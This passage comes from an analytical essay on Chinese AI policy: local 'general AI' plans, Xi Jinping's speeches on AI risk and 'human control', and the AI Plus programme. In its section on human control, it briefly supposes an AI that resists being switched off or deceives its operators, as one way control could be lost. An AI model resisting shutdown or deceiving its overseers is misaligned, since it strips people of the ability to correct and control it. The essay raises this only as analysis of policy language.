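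The phrase "general AI" occurs twice in the Shanghai document. In the cover notice, the agencies say they want to create an innovation ecosystem for general AI, which closely follows the Politburo's wording. In clause 1, they offer support for frontier research, including the basic theory of general AI, embodied AI and next-generation model designs. The rest of Shanghai's industrial policy is much like Beijing's but does not use the phrase.

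In April 2025 the city's economy commission used the phrase much more prominently. In its notice on "new-generation general AI" (2025) it invited Shanghai companies and institutes to take on tasks under a scheme called 揭榜挂帅, in which the government posts a list of problems and selects teams to solve them. The commission said that five fields had gradually become the focus of general AI's development:

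- For embodied intelligence, the commission wanted robots that can work unsupervised in real settings, along with better hands, joints and batteries.
- Scientific intelligence covered models for drug discovery, new materials and warnings of extreme weather.
- Under spatial intelligence, teams would work on machines' understanding of three-dimensional space, for use in virtual worlds and robot navigation.
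- Group intelligence meant coordinating many agents, such as fleets of drones or the machines in a factory.
- Brain-inspired intelligence was meant to reduce AI's energy use and overcome "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a model to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

Johnson reads the five as subfields of a comprehensive AGI agenda. "General AI" certainly can't mean "large models" here, since drone fleets and robot batteries are not large models. "AGI" doesn't fit well either, because forecasting a storm doesn't require human-level intelligence. The closest meaning is probably "AI beyond chatbots". Brain-inspired intelligence is the closest of the five to AGI research, because a system that can't retain what it has learned is unlikely to match a person at most tasks, but even there the commission wanted the work to lead to a new generation of brain–computer interfaces.

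Successful applicants had two years to finish their projects. On the application form, the commission asked for technical indicators and goals for 2027, and for evidence of improvement over existing technology, such as in speed, accuracy and energy use. It did not ask how the work would bring AGI closer. The commission offered introductions to customers and research partners. It would give city money only to projects of particularly high quality, and promised no fixed sum.

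Two weeks later Shanghai's science commission combined the two terms in a programme for basic research on "general AI large models". The call for proposals, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), offered 500,000 yuan for a year's work on topics such as robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills. In October the commission approved 21 projects at a total cost of 9.75 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025). Some could bear on AGI, such as those on models that keep learning after training. Others aim to explain how Chinese medicine works or to detect AI-generated pictures, and three study how to manage or track AI research.

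### Anhui, Guangdong and Shenzhen

Of these local governments, Anhui, an inland province and home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, came closest to setting a date for AGI. In its three-year plan, announced in October 2023 and republished by 宣城市科学技术局 as *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), the provincial government aimed to be among the first to "enter the era of general AI" (率先进入通用人工智能时代) by 2025.

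The rest of the sentence set much more modest conditions for entering the new era: ample computing power, open data, leading models, advanced applications and a large number of AI companies. The province also wanted models with hundreds of billions of parameters that could hold a conversation, write code, reason about school and university subjects, and handle images as well as text. These goals were demanding for a province in 2023, but they described improvements to products that already existed.

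Anhui's planners did look further ahead in a few lines. One clause, headed "Explore other paths to general AI", covers embodied and brain-inspired systems as well as symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules of logic. The word "other" implies that they saw large models as one path to something not yet reached. They also called for forward-looking research on the safety of "new types of general AI technology", separately from their list of known attacks on today's models. Most of the money, however, was for industry. The province planned an AI fund of at least 20 billion yuan to invest in companies.

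Guangdong followed with 22 measures on 13 November 2023. *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions” on development of the General Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Hong Kong's investment agency, InvestHK, translates the industry they cover as the "General Artificial Intelligence Industry". The province aimed to have more than 2,000 AI companies, a core industry worth 300 billion yuan and the most AI computing power in China by 2025. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 quotes the head of the province's science department, who justified the goal by citing Guangdong's strong industrial base, research resources, many uses for the technology and market size, reasons that could apply equally to other industries.

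Seven months later the province issued new measures, which CSET translates as *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* with AI. The new measures kept the target of 300 billion yuan by 2025. Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the new goals for 2027 are 440 billion yuan and 60 exaflops of computing power (60 billion billion calculations a second).

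Shenzhen, in Guangdong, hardly used the term "general AI". At the end of May 2023 it adopted an action plan on "high-quality development and high-level application" of AI, backed by a group of funds worth 100 billion yuan, according to Shen's digest. Its 2025–2026 plan, reproduced by Laoyaoba, mentions "general AI" only in the introductory lines, as an opportunity to seize. The plan's targets are more than 3,000 AI companies, 80 exaflops of computing power and at least 100 popular products such as AI glasses. Shenzhen committed as much money as any of its rivals, which suggests that a city's use of the term had little to do with how much it was prepared to spend.

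The city's English text of the Beijing measures does not define general AI as human-level intelligence, and neither do the plans of Shanghai, Anhui and Shenzhen. None of these governments predicted when human-level AI would arrive. The dates they set concern companies, computing power, industrial output and research projects.

### What they built and paid for

Beijing's public computing centre is the clearest example of a commitment being met. In March 2025 the city said that its AI Public Computing Platform had passed 10,000P (10 exaflops) and could support models with a trillion parameters (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled*, 2025). Such totals depend on the numerical precision officials use, so they are a poor way to compare cities. Beijing had meanwhile adopted a separate computing infrastructure plan up to 2027 to replace scattered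 facilities with large clusters (China Policy, *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*).

Beijing also increased its subsidies. In an early 2025 draft, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, Zhongguancun Science City proposed spending up to 300 million yuan a year on computing subsidies. Companies that used Chinese computing power could recover up to half of their costs, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. In *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025), the Beijing Municipal Government promised payments to companies that build leading industrial models or general-purpose agents for factories.

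The same Zhongguancun draft proposes a further 300 million yuan a year for technical research, with up to 30 million for a single project. It encourages work on new designs for large models and on "new paths" such as brain-inspired intelligence. This would fund the idea in clause 11, although the draft's funding clause does not mention general AI. A single project with the maximum funding would receive three times as much as Shanghai's whole programme on "general AI large models".

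A year later, Beijing's economy bureau published *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), which set out who could apply for its computing vouchers. New-style research institutes qualified if they worked on areas such as embodied AI, agents, AI for science and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Companies could qualify by launching a newly registered model, or by spending at least 20 million yuan on computing power for certain industrial projects. Beijing was therefore still supporting some of the more exploratory research in the 2023 measures, but officials now described it by its technical names.

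Shanghai had encouraged its Pudong and Xuhui districts to build clusters of large-model companies. *从上海到世界* (Huang and Qiao, 2025), an article in the *China Securities Journal*, reports that by July 2025 the Xuhui cluster had more than 500 AI companies around it and the Pudong cluster nearly 200. The news site Huanqiu (2026), in *在打造新质生产力中展现“上海担当”*, puts the 2025 output of the city's 394 larger AI companies at over 637 billion yuan, up 39.5% from the year before. We can't tell from these totals how much of that growth the measures caused, because investors were pouring money into AI companies everywhere.

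Anhui's provincial government set a target of more than 20,000P of AI computing power in its 2025 investment plan, carried by Laoyaoba. Hefei, the provincial capital, had over 1,500 AI companies in its high-tech zone and more than 30 industry-specific models, many of them built on iFlytek's models, according to another Huanqiu (环球网) article. The city now aims for 40,000P of total computing power. These are substantial results for an industrial policy, and the local governments had promised only results of this kind.

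### An achievable goal or a new label

Johnson calls Beijing's 2023 measures the first systematic local policy document to treat AGI as an achievable goal. "Systematic" is fair, because the measures cover everything from chips to research ethics and earlier local uses of the term were much less substantial. "Achievable" has less support in the text. The city said it would look for paths to general AI, which implies that it thought the search worthwhile, but it set no milestone for judging success. Johnson also says the city emphasised "AGI evaluation platforms", but the official English text describes them as platforms for evaluating large models, so one of his examples of AGI policy depends on his wording.

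Chan reads this as ordinary AI policy under another name, which fits 20 of the 21 clauses. That reading also explains why Shanghai and Shenzhen could do much the same things under other titles, and why Guangdong could change its title and keep its target. It does not explain clause 11, because a government interested only in spreading today's products would have little reason to pay for brain-inspired computing or the theory of general intelligence. Beijing was also already supporting an institute devoted to such research. Anhui's "other paths" and the Zhongguancun research budget similarly suggest an interest in more than today's products.

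Chan is therefore right about most of what local governments did, but Johnson has noticed a smaller, longer-term research effort that Chan's account tends to hide. That effort gives Johnson's conclusion only limited support, because local officials were funding several speculative approaches at once and did not say that any of them was close to working. The research also continued after some officials stopped using the term "general AI", so a search for that phrase alone would miss the research clause in the Zhongguancun draft but include Beijing's hotline and Guangdong's factories.

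### Why local officials take up national phrases

Local leaders have to show their superiors that they are carrying out national instructions, and the quickest way is to use the approved words. Under its plan, Anhui required monthly progress reports, quarterly reviews and an annual summary from its working groups, and promised public commendation for people and offices that did well. It would also award successful cities the title "General AI Demonstration City", with equivalent titles for counties, districts and industrial parks. A county that called its programme a large-model plan would have made its application harder. These incentives gave officials good reasons to adopt the phrase "general AI", though they don't prove that promotions depended on it.

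Money is another reason. Anhui's planners hoped to win a national computing centre, and to get one a province has to persuade central government officials that it is serving a national priority. Beijing's voucher rules similarly allow companies with projects on an MIIT list to qualify for the city's help. Provinces also compete for companies and engineers. In 2023 Beijing wanted to be a globally influential hub, Guangdong a national leader and Anhui one of the first into the new era. Governors would not have wanted their provinces to be without a plan for general AI.

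A vague phrase suits this competition because officials can attach it to existing projects. Beijing's spring 2023 draft, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, opens with "new-generation AI", the wording of the 2017 national plan. The May measures were about general AI. The city's plan for 2024–2025 implemented the national "AI+" programme. Each document, whatever its slogan, called for more computing power, data or applications.

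The newer slogan, "AI Plus", spread in the same way. When the administration of Beijing's eastern sub-centre drafted *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施* in October 2025, it cited the State Council's AI Plus opinions and two city plans as its basis, but did not name the general AI measures. Shanghai's economy commission invited proposals for AI Plus projects in a 2025 notice on carrying out the national programme, with targets of at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 model applications by the end of 2027. Anhui kept the older phrase when it published version 2.0 of its policies for the "general AI industry" in August 2025, the same month the State Council issued its opinions. According to Taibo's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025), the province would refund 20% of the development costs of outstanding applications, up to a million yuan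 each.

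## What has Xi Jinping said about AI's power and its dangers?

Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the armed forces, and officials at every level study his speeches for guidance. If China's leaders expected AGI soon, some sign of it should appear in those speeches before it appeared in a provincial plan. Xinhua publishes the full text of his speeches to international conferences, but only a readout, mostly paraphrase, of Politburo study sessions. A subject missing from a readout may therefore still have been discussed, but if it is missing from a full text, Xi or his speechwriters chose to leave it out.

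### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

In September 2018 Xi sent a letter to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He wrote that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government, according to a July 2026 Xinhua summary of his views. This is still one of his most concrete lists of dangers. His main statements since then have not mentioned employment, the item on the list that would matter most if machines came to match people.

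The Politburo held its first study session on AI that October, with a lecture by Gao Wen. In the readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi calls AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls other technologies along. Xinhua's later summary lists four phrases from the session that contain the word "strategic". Three of them concern how AI could help China seize a new industrial revolution, win the initiative in global technological competition and raise its productivity.

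Xi also urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the known frontier of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory. This is the most ambitious passage in the readout. It could include AGI research, but also work on almost any other hard problem in AI, and Xi did not say what he hoped scientists would find. He was much more specific about uses, which ranged from medicine and elder care to public security and government decision-making. He dealt with the dangers in a few lines, asking officials to prevent "potential risks", study legal and ethical questions, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

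By the second session, on 25 April 2025, the United States had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek had shown what a Chinese company could do despite those restrictions. Xi said that China's AI had made a comprehensive leap but still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The sentence about weaknesses is missing from CSET's English version, but CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* includes it in both Chinese and English. Xi called for China to overcome these weaknesses through self-reliance, using the "new nationwide system", the Party's term for mobilising state bodies, laboratories and firms behind a priority, to master high-end chips and basic software.

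Xi also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications", in CSET's translation. He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market. These advantages would help a country spread a technology through its economy, but only the data would directly help much in developing AGI. Xi wanted companies to lead joint work with universities and research institutes. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, a commentary on the readout, describes this as the first time the top leadership explicitly endorsed that arrangement.

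Xi spoke about danger more strongly than in 2018. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, write in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum edited by Graham Webster, that the leadership had never before described AI risks as unprecedented. They add that it is unusual for this kind of document to give safety a whole paragraph. In the same forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then.

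The change is real, but Wagner and Zhou found similar emergency mechanisms in China's 2021 guidelines on AI ethics and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. They also note that Xi did not name a particular technology or describe how things might go wrong. They think the session may have covered the most serious dangers, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly discuss them, but they say this is unconfirmed.

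Singer sees another sign of safety researchers' influence in Xi's description of AI as a potential "international public good", a phrase Singer traces to a statement from a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice. But Xi was introducing a passage on helping poorer countries acquire AI, so even if he borrowed the phrase, he used it for a different purpose.

He returned to that theme in November 2025 at a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in South Korea. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* (2025), he said AI is "very important for shaping the future" and should be beneficial, safe and fair. He also called for open-source cooperation and for closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't.

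### A speech to governors and a speech to the world

On 20 January 2026, Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which credits the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation". According to the article, he compared it to the changes brought by the industrial revolution and the early Internet, and grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology as a frontier technology.

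The version of the speech that *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published at the end of April does not contain the phrase "epoch-making" or the historical comparisons. Xi may have used them and his editors may have cut them later. The press report is probably otherwise close to what he said, because its quotation about not rushing in "all at once" matches the published Chinese. In the more restrained authorised text, Xi says that an AI-led technological revolution is accelerating and creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working, and that it also brings "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患). That wording is much milder than the "unprecedented" risks of nine months earlier.

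Xi gave AI and China's ageing, shrinking population as his two examples of how the country's circumstances were changing. He said only that the two trends were closely linked and that officials should track them. A leader who thought that machines would soon do most human thinking might well have said more about the connection, since such machines would transform the outlook for a country running short of workers.

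In the published text of the speech, Xi warns officials about how they pursue "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The term includes AI, but Xi does not name AI in this warning. He tells officials to suit their plans to local conditions, not to rush in together or follow fashion, and not to throw away the strengths of older industries. On infrastructure, he asks them to weigh costs against returns and not to build so far ahead of need that they waste money. Tom's Hardware reads the speech as a warning to provinces against an AI spending race. It also connects the infrastructure advice with China's idle data centres, which is a reasonable guess.

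Xi also complained that some local governments and departments had written plans that blindly followed trends, raised targets at each level of government, or were carelessly contracted out. He did not mention their general AI plans, but he may have had in mind promises like Anhui's to enter "the era of general AI" by 2025. The warning is evidence that he opposed haste in the provinces, but weaker evidence that he opposed a national push for AGI, because a government that wanted to concentrate its chips and engineers in a few places would also tell other places to stop acquiring them. Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on future industries, and the headline of its readout, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, again calls for steady progress.

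Xi said much more about AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) begins with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where American researchers launched AI as a field. Xi then places AI in a line of inventions: the steam engine, which brought industrial civilisation; electricity, which "brightened up modern society"; and the Internet. He says each of them reshaped how people work and live and enabled a great leap in development.

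He then asks four questions. The first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others are how to stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, how to deal with ethical problems, and how to share AI as the gap between countries widens. The first question doesn't fit the comparison he has just made, because steam engines don't think. It is the closest Xi comes in these statements to describing a machine that resembles a person. But people have called computers "thinking machines" since the 1940s, when computers could do little more than arithmetic, and Xi does not say how well he expects the new ones to think.

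Xi made four proposals, on openness, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. The security proposal contains his fullest statement on risk. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", meaning those that arise from the technology itself and those that follow from its use. He said they should pass laws and set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

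Xi ended the security proposal by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. Both this objection and his line that AI should be no country's "solo performance" were aimed at American controls on technology. In the Straits Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*, the analyst Poe Zhao said that the United States still had a clear lead in advanced chips and the computing power for the strongest models. Because China is behind, it has its own reasons to ask for openness and for limits on how the United States may use its advantage.

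Describing China's achievements, Xi said its core AI industries were worth at least a trillion yuan and mentioned smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing. Xinhua's summary puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If officials are still counting the same industries, China passed the 2017 AI plan's 2030 target five years early, without anyone in the leadership claiming that AGI had come closer.

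### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi also told Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that their two countries had the ability and the responsibility to make sure that AI's development was "always under human control", as the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too.

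The summit also linked the word "superintelligence" to Chinese policy for the first time at this level, though the Americans introduced it. That Monday, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". By Friday, the White House was calling it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in its fact sheet. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, reports the American claim that both leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI".

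Xi's quoted remarks that week refer only to AI. American officials seem to use the new term to mean the same thing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials call artificial intelligence "superintelligence". Even if Xi did accept the label, that would reflect his diplomacy with Trump and wouldn't show whether he expects AI far more capable than people.

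Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua.

Xi sounded quite different when he addressed the rest of APEC that week. The day before he met Trump, he praised the region's companies for producing large AI models "in large numbers" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, he told the region's leaders that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth and that they should encourage AI's broad application (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He did not mention any danger from AI.

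| Statement | How powerful AI is | Earlier technology | Dangers | General AI, AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, Politburo | A strategic technology that pulls others along | None | Unspecified "potential risks"; legal, ethical and social issues | No |
| April 2025, Politburo | A strategic technology, "profoundly changing" how people live and produce | None | "Unprecedented", but unspecified | No |
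| January 2026, provincial and ministerial leaders | Creating new ways of working and living; "epoch-making" in press reports only | Industrial revolution and early Internet, in press reports only | "Some latent hazards" | No |
| July 2026, World AI Conference | A new engine of world growth | Steam engine, electricity, Internet | Abuse, AI outside human control, "inherent and secondary" risks, a wider gap between countries | No, but he refers to "thinking machines" |
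| September and November 2026, to Trump | One of the first matters for the two powers to discuss | None | Safety risks, AI outside human control | Only in the American account |
| November 2026, APEC leaders | An engine of growth | None | None | No |

Xi has come to rate AI as more important, first describing it as a technology that could help China catch up and later ranking it with electricity. He rated its dangers high in April 2025, low in January 2026 and high again that July. Differences in audience explain these changes at least as well as the dates do.

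### Whether the 2025 session endorsed AGI

In his Jamestown Foundation essay, Johnson interprets the April 2025 session as a tacit endorsement of the view that AGI is attainable. Chan in effect disagrees, pointing out that the readout never mentions AGI. But the readout doesn't mention language models either, so the omission is weak evidence against Johnson's interpretation.

Johnson's case is harder to make because he must infer from the readout a belief that Xi did not express. His best evidence is Xi's call for breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools", which goes beyond spreading existing products. But Xi called for much the same breakthroughs in 2018, when language models could barely hold a conversation. If the call showed that Xi thought AGI was attainable, he had thought so since at least 2018, and the 2025 session added nothing new.

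Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's forum, argues somewhat like Johnson that Chinese policymakers appear "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She starts instead from Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift", a phrase that AI researchers abroad use for jumps in capability. She also found the phrase twice in a March 2025 *People's Daily* article, once in a passage about redefining "the boundaries of human wisdom" and once in a passage about upgrading traditional industries.

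Xi's sentence, however, refers to a shift in the paradigm of scientific research (科研范式). He wanted scientists in every field to use AI to change how they work, which they can do with existing software. Costigan's broader claim, that Beijing would rather govern AGI than forbid it, is plausible without this evidence, since nothing Xi said would have led a company to stop working on AGI. But Beijing could tolerate AGI research without expecting AGI to arrive.

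Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, takes the opposite view from Johnson. She thinks the session shows that China believes it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI. Her best argument is that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and on access to computing power and data across the country, and did not put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. This is good evidence against a race in the years before the session, but little evidence of whether Xi thinks AGI is possible in the long run.

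The Politburo's lecturer was Zheng Nanning, whom Helen Toner of CSET, in the same forum, describes as an old-school machine-learning researcher specialising in computer vision and pattern recognition. Geopolitechs adds that he founded a well-known Chinese self-driving contest and in 1986 helped set up the country's first AI institute. Toner infers from the choice of lecturer that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments such as language models. She may be right, but Zheng's specialism is weak evidence of what he told the Politburo.

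The July 2026 speech is a better test of Johnson's reading than the 2025 session, because Xinhua printed Xi's own words at length and AI was far more capable by then. Xi opened with the founders of the field and went on to thinking machines, which gave him a chance to mention human-level AI. He instead compared AI to electricity, the comparison Chan uses to describe the view he attributes to Chinese policymakers. Three days earlier, Xinhua's reporters had summarised Xi's guidance on AI since 2018 without using the phrase "general AI". Xi may still privately believe that AGI will come one day, but he has not said in any major speech on AI that it is close.

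### What "human control" implies

Xi's repeated calls for AI to remain under human control might mean that he expects systems that could escape it. His July 2026 speech gives this reading some support, because he treated the technology's "inherent" risks as separate from misuse and, in the same passage, called both for AI to stay under human control and for an end to abuse. am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026) reports the Chinese wording, which is also more specific than before. In 2018 and 2025 he wanted AI to be 可控 ("controllable"), without saying by whom, while in 2026 he wanted it always "under the control of humanity" (處於人類控制之下).

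The older word, "controllable", is ambiguous, while the newer phrase, "human control", clearly refers to people controlling the machine. In the 2025 readout, Xi also asks for chips and software that are 自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable". DigiChina's editors explain that this means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. An official who heard "controllable" twice in one speech could therefore think first of American suppliers.

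An unnamed American official quoted by the L.A. Times went further and said that Xi's remarks in Washington reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Xi did not say that containment might fail. The official may well have had good information from the talks, but American officials who wanted an agreement on AI also had a reason to describe the Chinese as worried.

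One simpler explanation for the phrase is military. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. A general could break that rule today by letting software choose targets, even if the software never escaped human control. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not limit human control to weapons, so Bessent may have been describing only the part that interested U.S. officials. Still, his is the most specific explanation of the phrase from anyone who was there.

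Habitual repetition also makes Xi's wording a poor measure of what he expects, though it can show that a leader cares about something. His sentence about unprecedented opportunities and risks was striking when he used it in April 2025, but by July 2026 Xinhua's reporters were repeating it almost word for word as a link between two paragraphs. "Always under human control" may be becoming a stock phrase too, since Xi used it in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen within about four months.

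All three of those occasions were international. When Xi described China's own regulation in the Shanghai speech, he repeated the familiar promise to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". The published version of his January speech to provincial leaders contains nothing about human control. If he expected Chinese systems to slip out of control in the next few years, the officials who supervise their developers would need to hear it more urgently than foreign guests would.

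Xi does not describe in any of these statements how people might lose control of AI, for instance through a system that resists being switched off or deceives its operators. He asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which officials could use against such a system, but also against a chatbot that leaks state secrets or a model that helps someone attack a power grid. His language allows for the danger of AI escaping human control, and he may take it seriously, but these statements don't show that he expects it to happen.

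## Does the AI Plus initiative put applications ahead of AGI?

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications". Four months later the State Council applied that approach to almost the whole economy through AI Plus (人工智能+). The programme's dated targets cover the use of AI, the industries that develop around it and cooperation with other countries. The State Council also ordered some basic research on AI models, but did not name AGI as its goal.

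### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

AI Plus resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 initiative to spread the internet through industry and public services. Chan cites this resemblance in arguing that Beijing isn't racing to AGI. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that what mattered was who could make the most of it over the long run. A government that sees the internet this way would worry less about another country reaching AGI first, as long as its own factories and hospitals could use the technology soon afterwards.

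The phrase "AI+" first entered the Government Work Report in 2024, according to a study by the state broadcaster China Media Group and Alibaba's cloud division. In April 2025, the Politburo called for faster progress on AI Plus. Soon afterward, an article on the *People's Daily* website described AI as a general-purpose technology, as Gao Wen had, and said that combining it with other fields can raise efficiency and create new kinds of business. In the same article, Han Jian of MIIT's research institute CCID called AI Plus a way for China to seize the commanding heights in global technology, but he did not name AGI as the goal.

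The State Council approved the plan on 31 July 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. It published the plan on 26 August.

### What the State Council ordered

The State Council (2025) issued the plan as a set of "Opinions" and named six fields of action:

| Field | Examples of what officials must promote |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science; AI in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G |
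| Industry | AI in factory design and production, crop breeding, finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, home devices and companion apps |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, training in AI skills |
| Governance | Automated government paperwork, disaster warning, public security, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for poorer countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

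The State Council wants China to combine AI broadly with these six fields by 2027 and to raise the penetration rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications above 70%. By 2030 the rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The State Council gave no number for the 2035 goal and no test for whether China has reached it.

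Eight supporting measures follow, on models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and safety. Several of them, like the six fields, promote the use of AI. Officials must build datasets with applications in mind, set up pilot bases where industries can try AI out, and tolerate failed trials. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, reads the whole document as a plan for diffusion, or spreading AI through the economy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he finds the supporting sections rather vague and largely a rehash of existing policy.

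The State Council called for more public and private money but named no sum. It put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, in charge of coordination. That choice fits a programme to change industry more than a scientific project to build AGI.

### What the 70% would measure

The State Council used the same term, 普及率 (how widespread something is), for 2027 and 2030, so it was raising a single target, although CSET's translators wrote "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The State Council said to count smart devices, agents "and other applications" (等应用), but did not say what they should be a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also finds no guidance on how to measure penetration.

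The target could refer to a share of devices. China Electronics News (2025), a trade paper, gives internet-connected cars, AI phones and smart home equipment as examples, and calls passing 70% by 2027 an "optimistic estimate". According to a white paper on mobile AI, AI phones made up 22% of the Chinese phone market in 2024, up from 3% the year before. If officials count AI phones toward the target, China could get most of the way there as people replace their old phones.

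Measuring the target as a share of people would give a different result, and estimates of how many people use AI already vary by source. According to China Electronics News, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in July 2025 that 249 million Chinese internet users were using AI at the end of 2024 and 570 million by May 2025. He concluded that the number had doubled in half a year. But the first figure comes from CNNIC, the official internet statistics body, and the second from QuestMobile, a private data company, so some of the increase may reflect different counting methods. CNNIC publishes its survey twice a year, and the 2025 edition, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), covers generative AI, so the State Council could have defined its target using an existing survey.

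The headline of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, uses a third reading of the 90% figure, as a share of the whole economy. This would be a far more demanding goal than putting AI into 90% of new phones, and the headline predicts that the effort won't work.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, does not think Beijing means to enforce the numbers. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she calls them aspirational goals and signals to Party officials and companies about where the central government expects them to put their efforts. Plans for particular industries and provinces contain more detailed instructions. The lack of a definition supports her view, since superiors can hardly punish a governor for missing a percentage without an agreed way to calculate it.

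Local officials can still compete over a signal. In December 2025 the AI Plus plan of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, copied the State Council's undefined phrase and promised to reach the figures sooner, with 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027. A month later Xi complained about officials who raise targets at each level of government. The city's next plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), has the national figure of 90% for 2030, although there was little room to go higher. Its table of indicators includes a column for 2025 levels, so the city at least intends to measure some of its progress.

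A national standard issued in 2026 may make the device count more exact. According to China Electronics News, it defines AI terminals, grades them by intelligence and sets out how to test them. Officials can use it to decide which phones qualify, though they would still need to decide what total to measure them against.

The target measures use, whatever the denominator. China could exceed 90% with better versions of products already on sale in 2025, and a Chinese laboratory could build AGI without changing the figure.

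### What the Chinese text says about models and research

Chan is right that AI Plus makes no direct reference to AGI. The Chinese text of the Opinions does not contain the phrase 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), or even the word 通用 ("general"). It also does not contain "AGI", "strong AI" or any term for superintelligence. "Large model" occurs only once, in a line about large models for science (科学大模型), so the State Council did not simply substitute that term for "general AI".

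The term "AGI" was still acceptable in official circles. Chan notes that a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, discusses AGI explicitly. In the report's preface, however, CAICT sums up the progress of 2025 as AI's move from "having ability" to "being useful".

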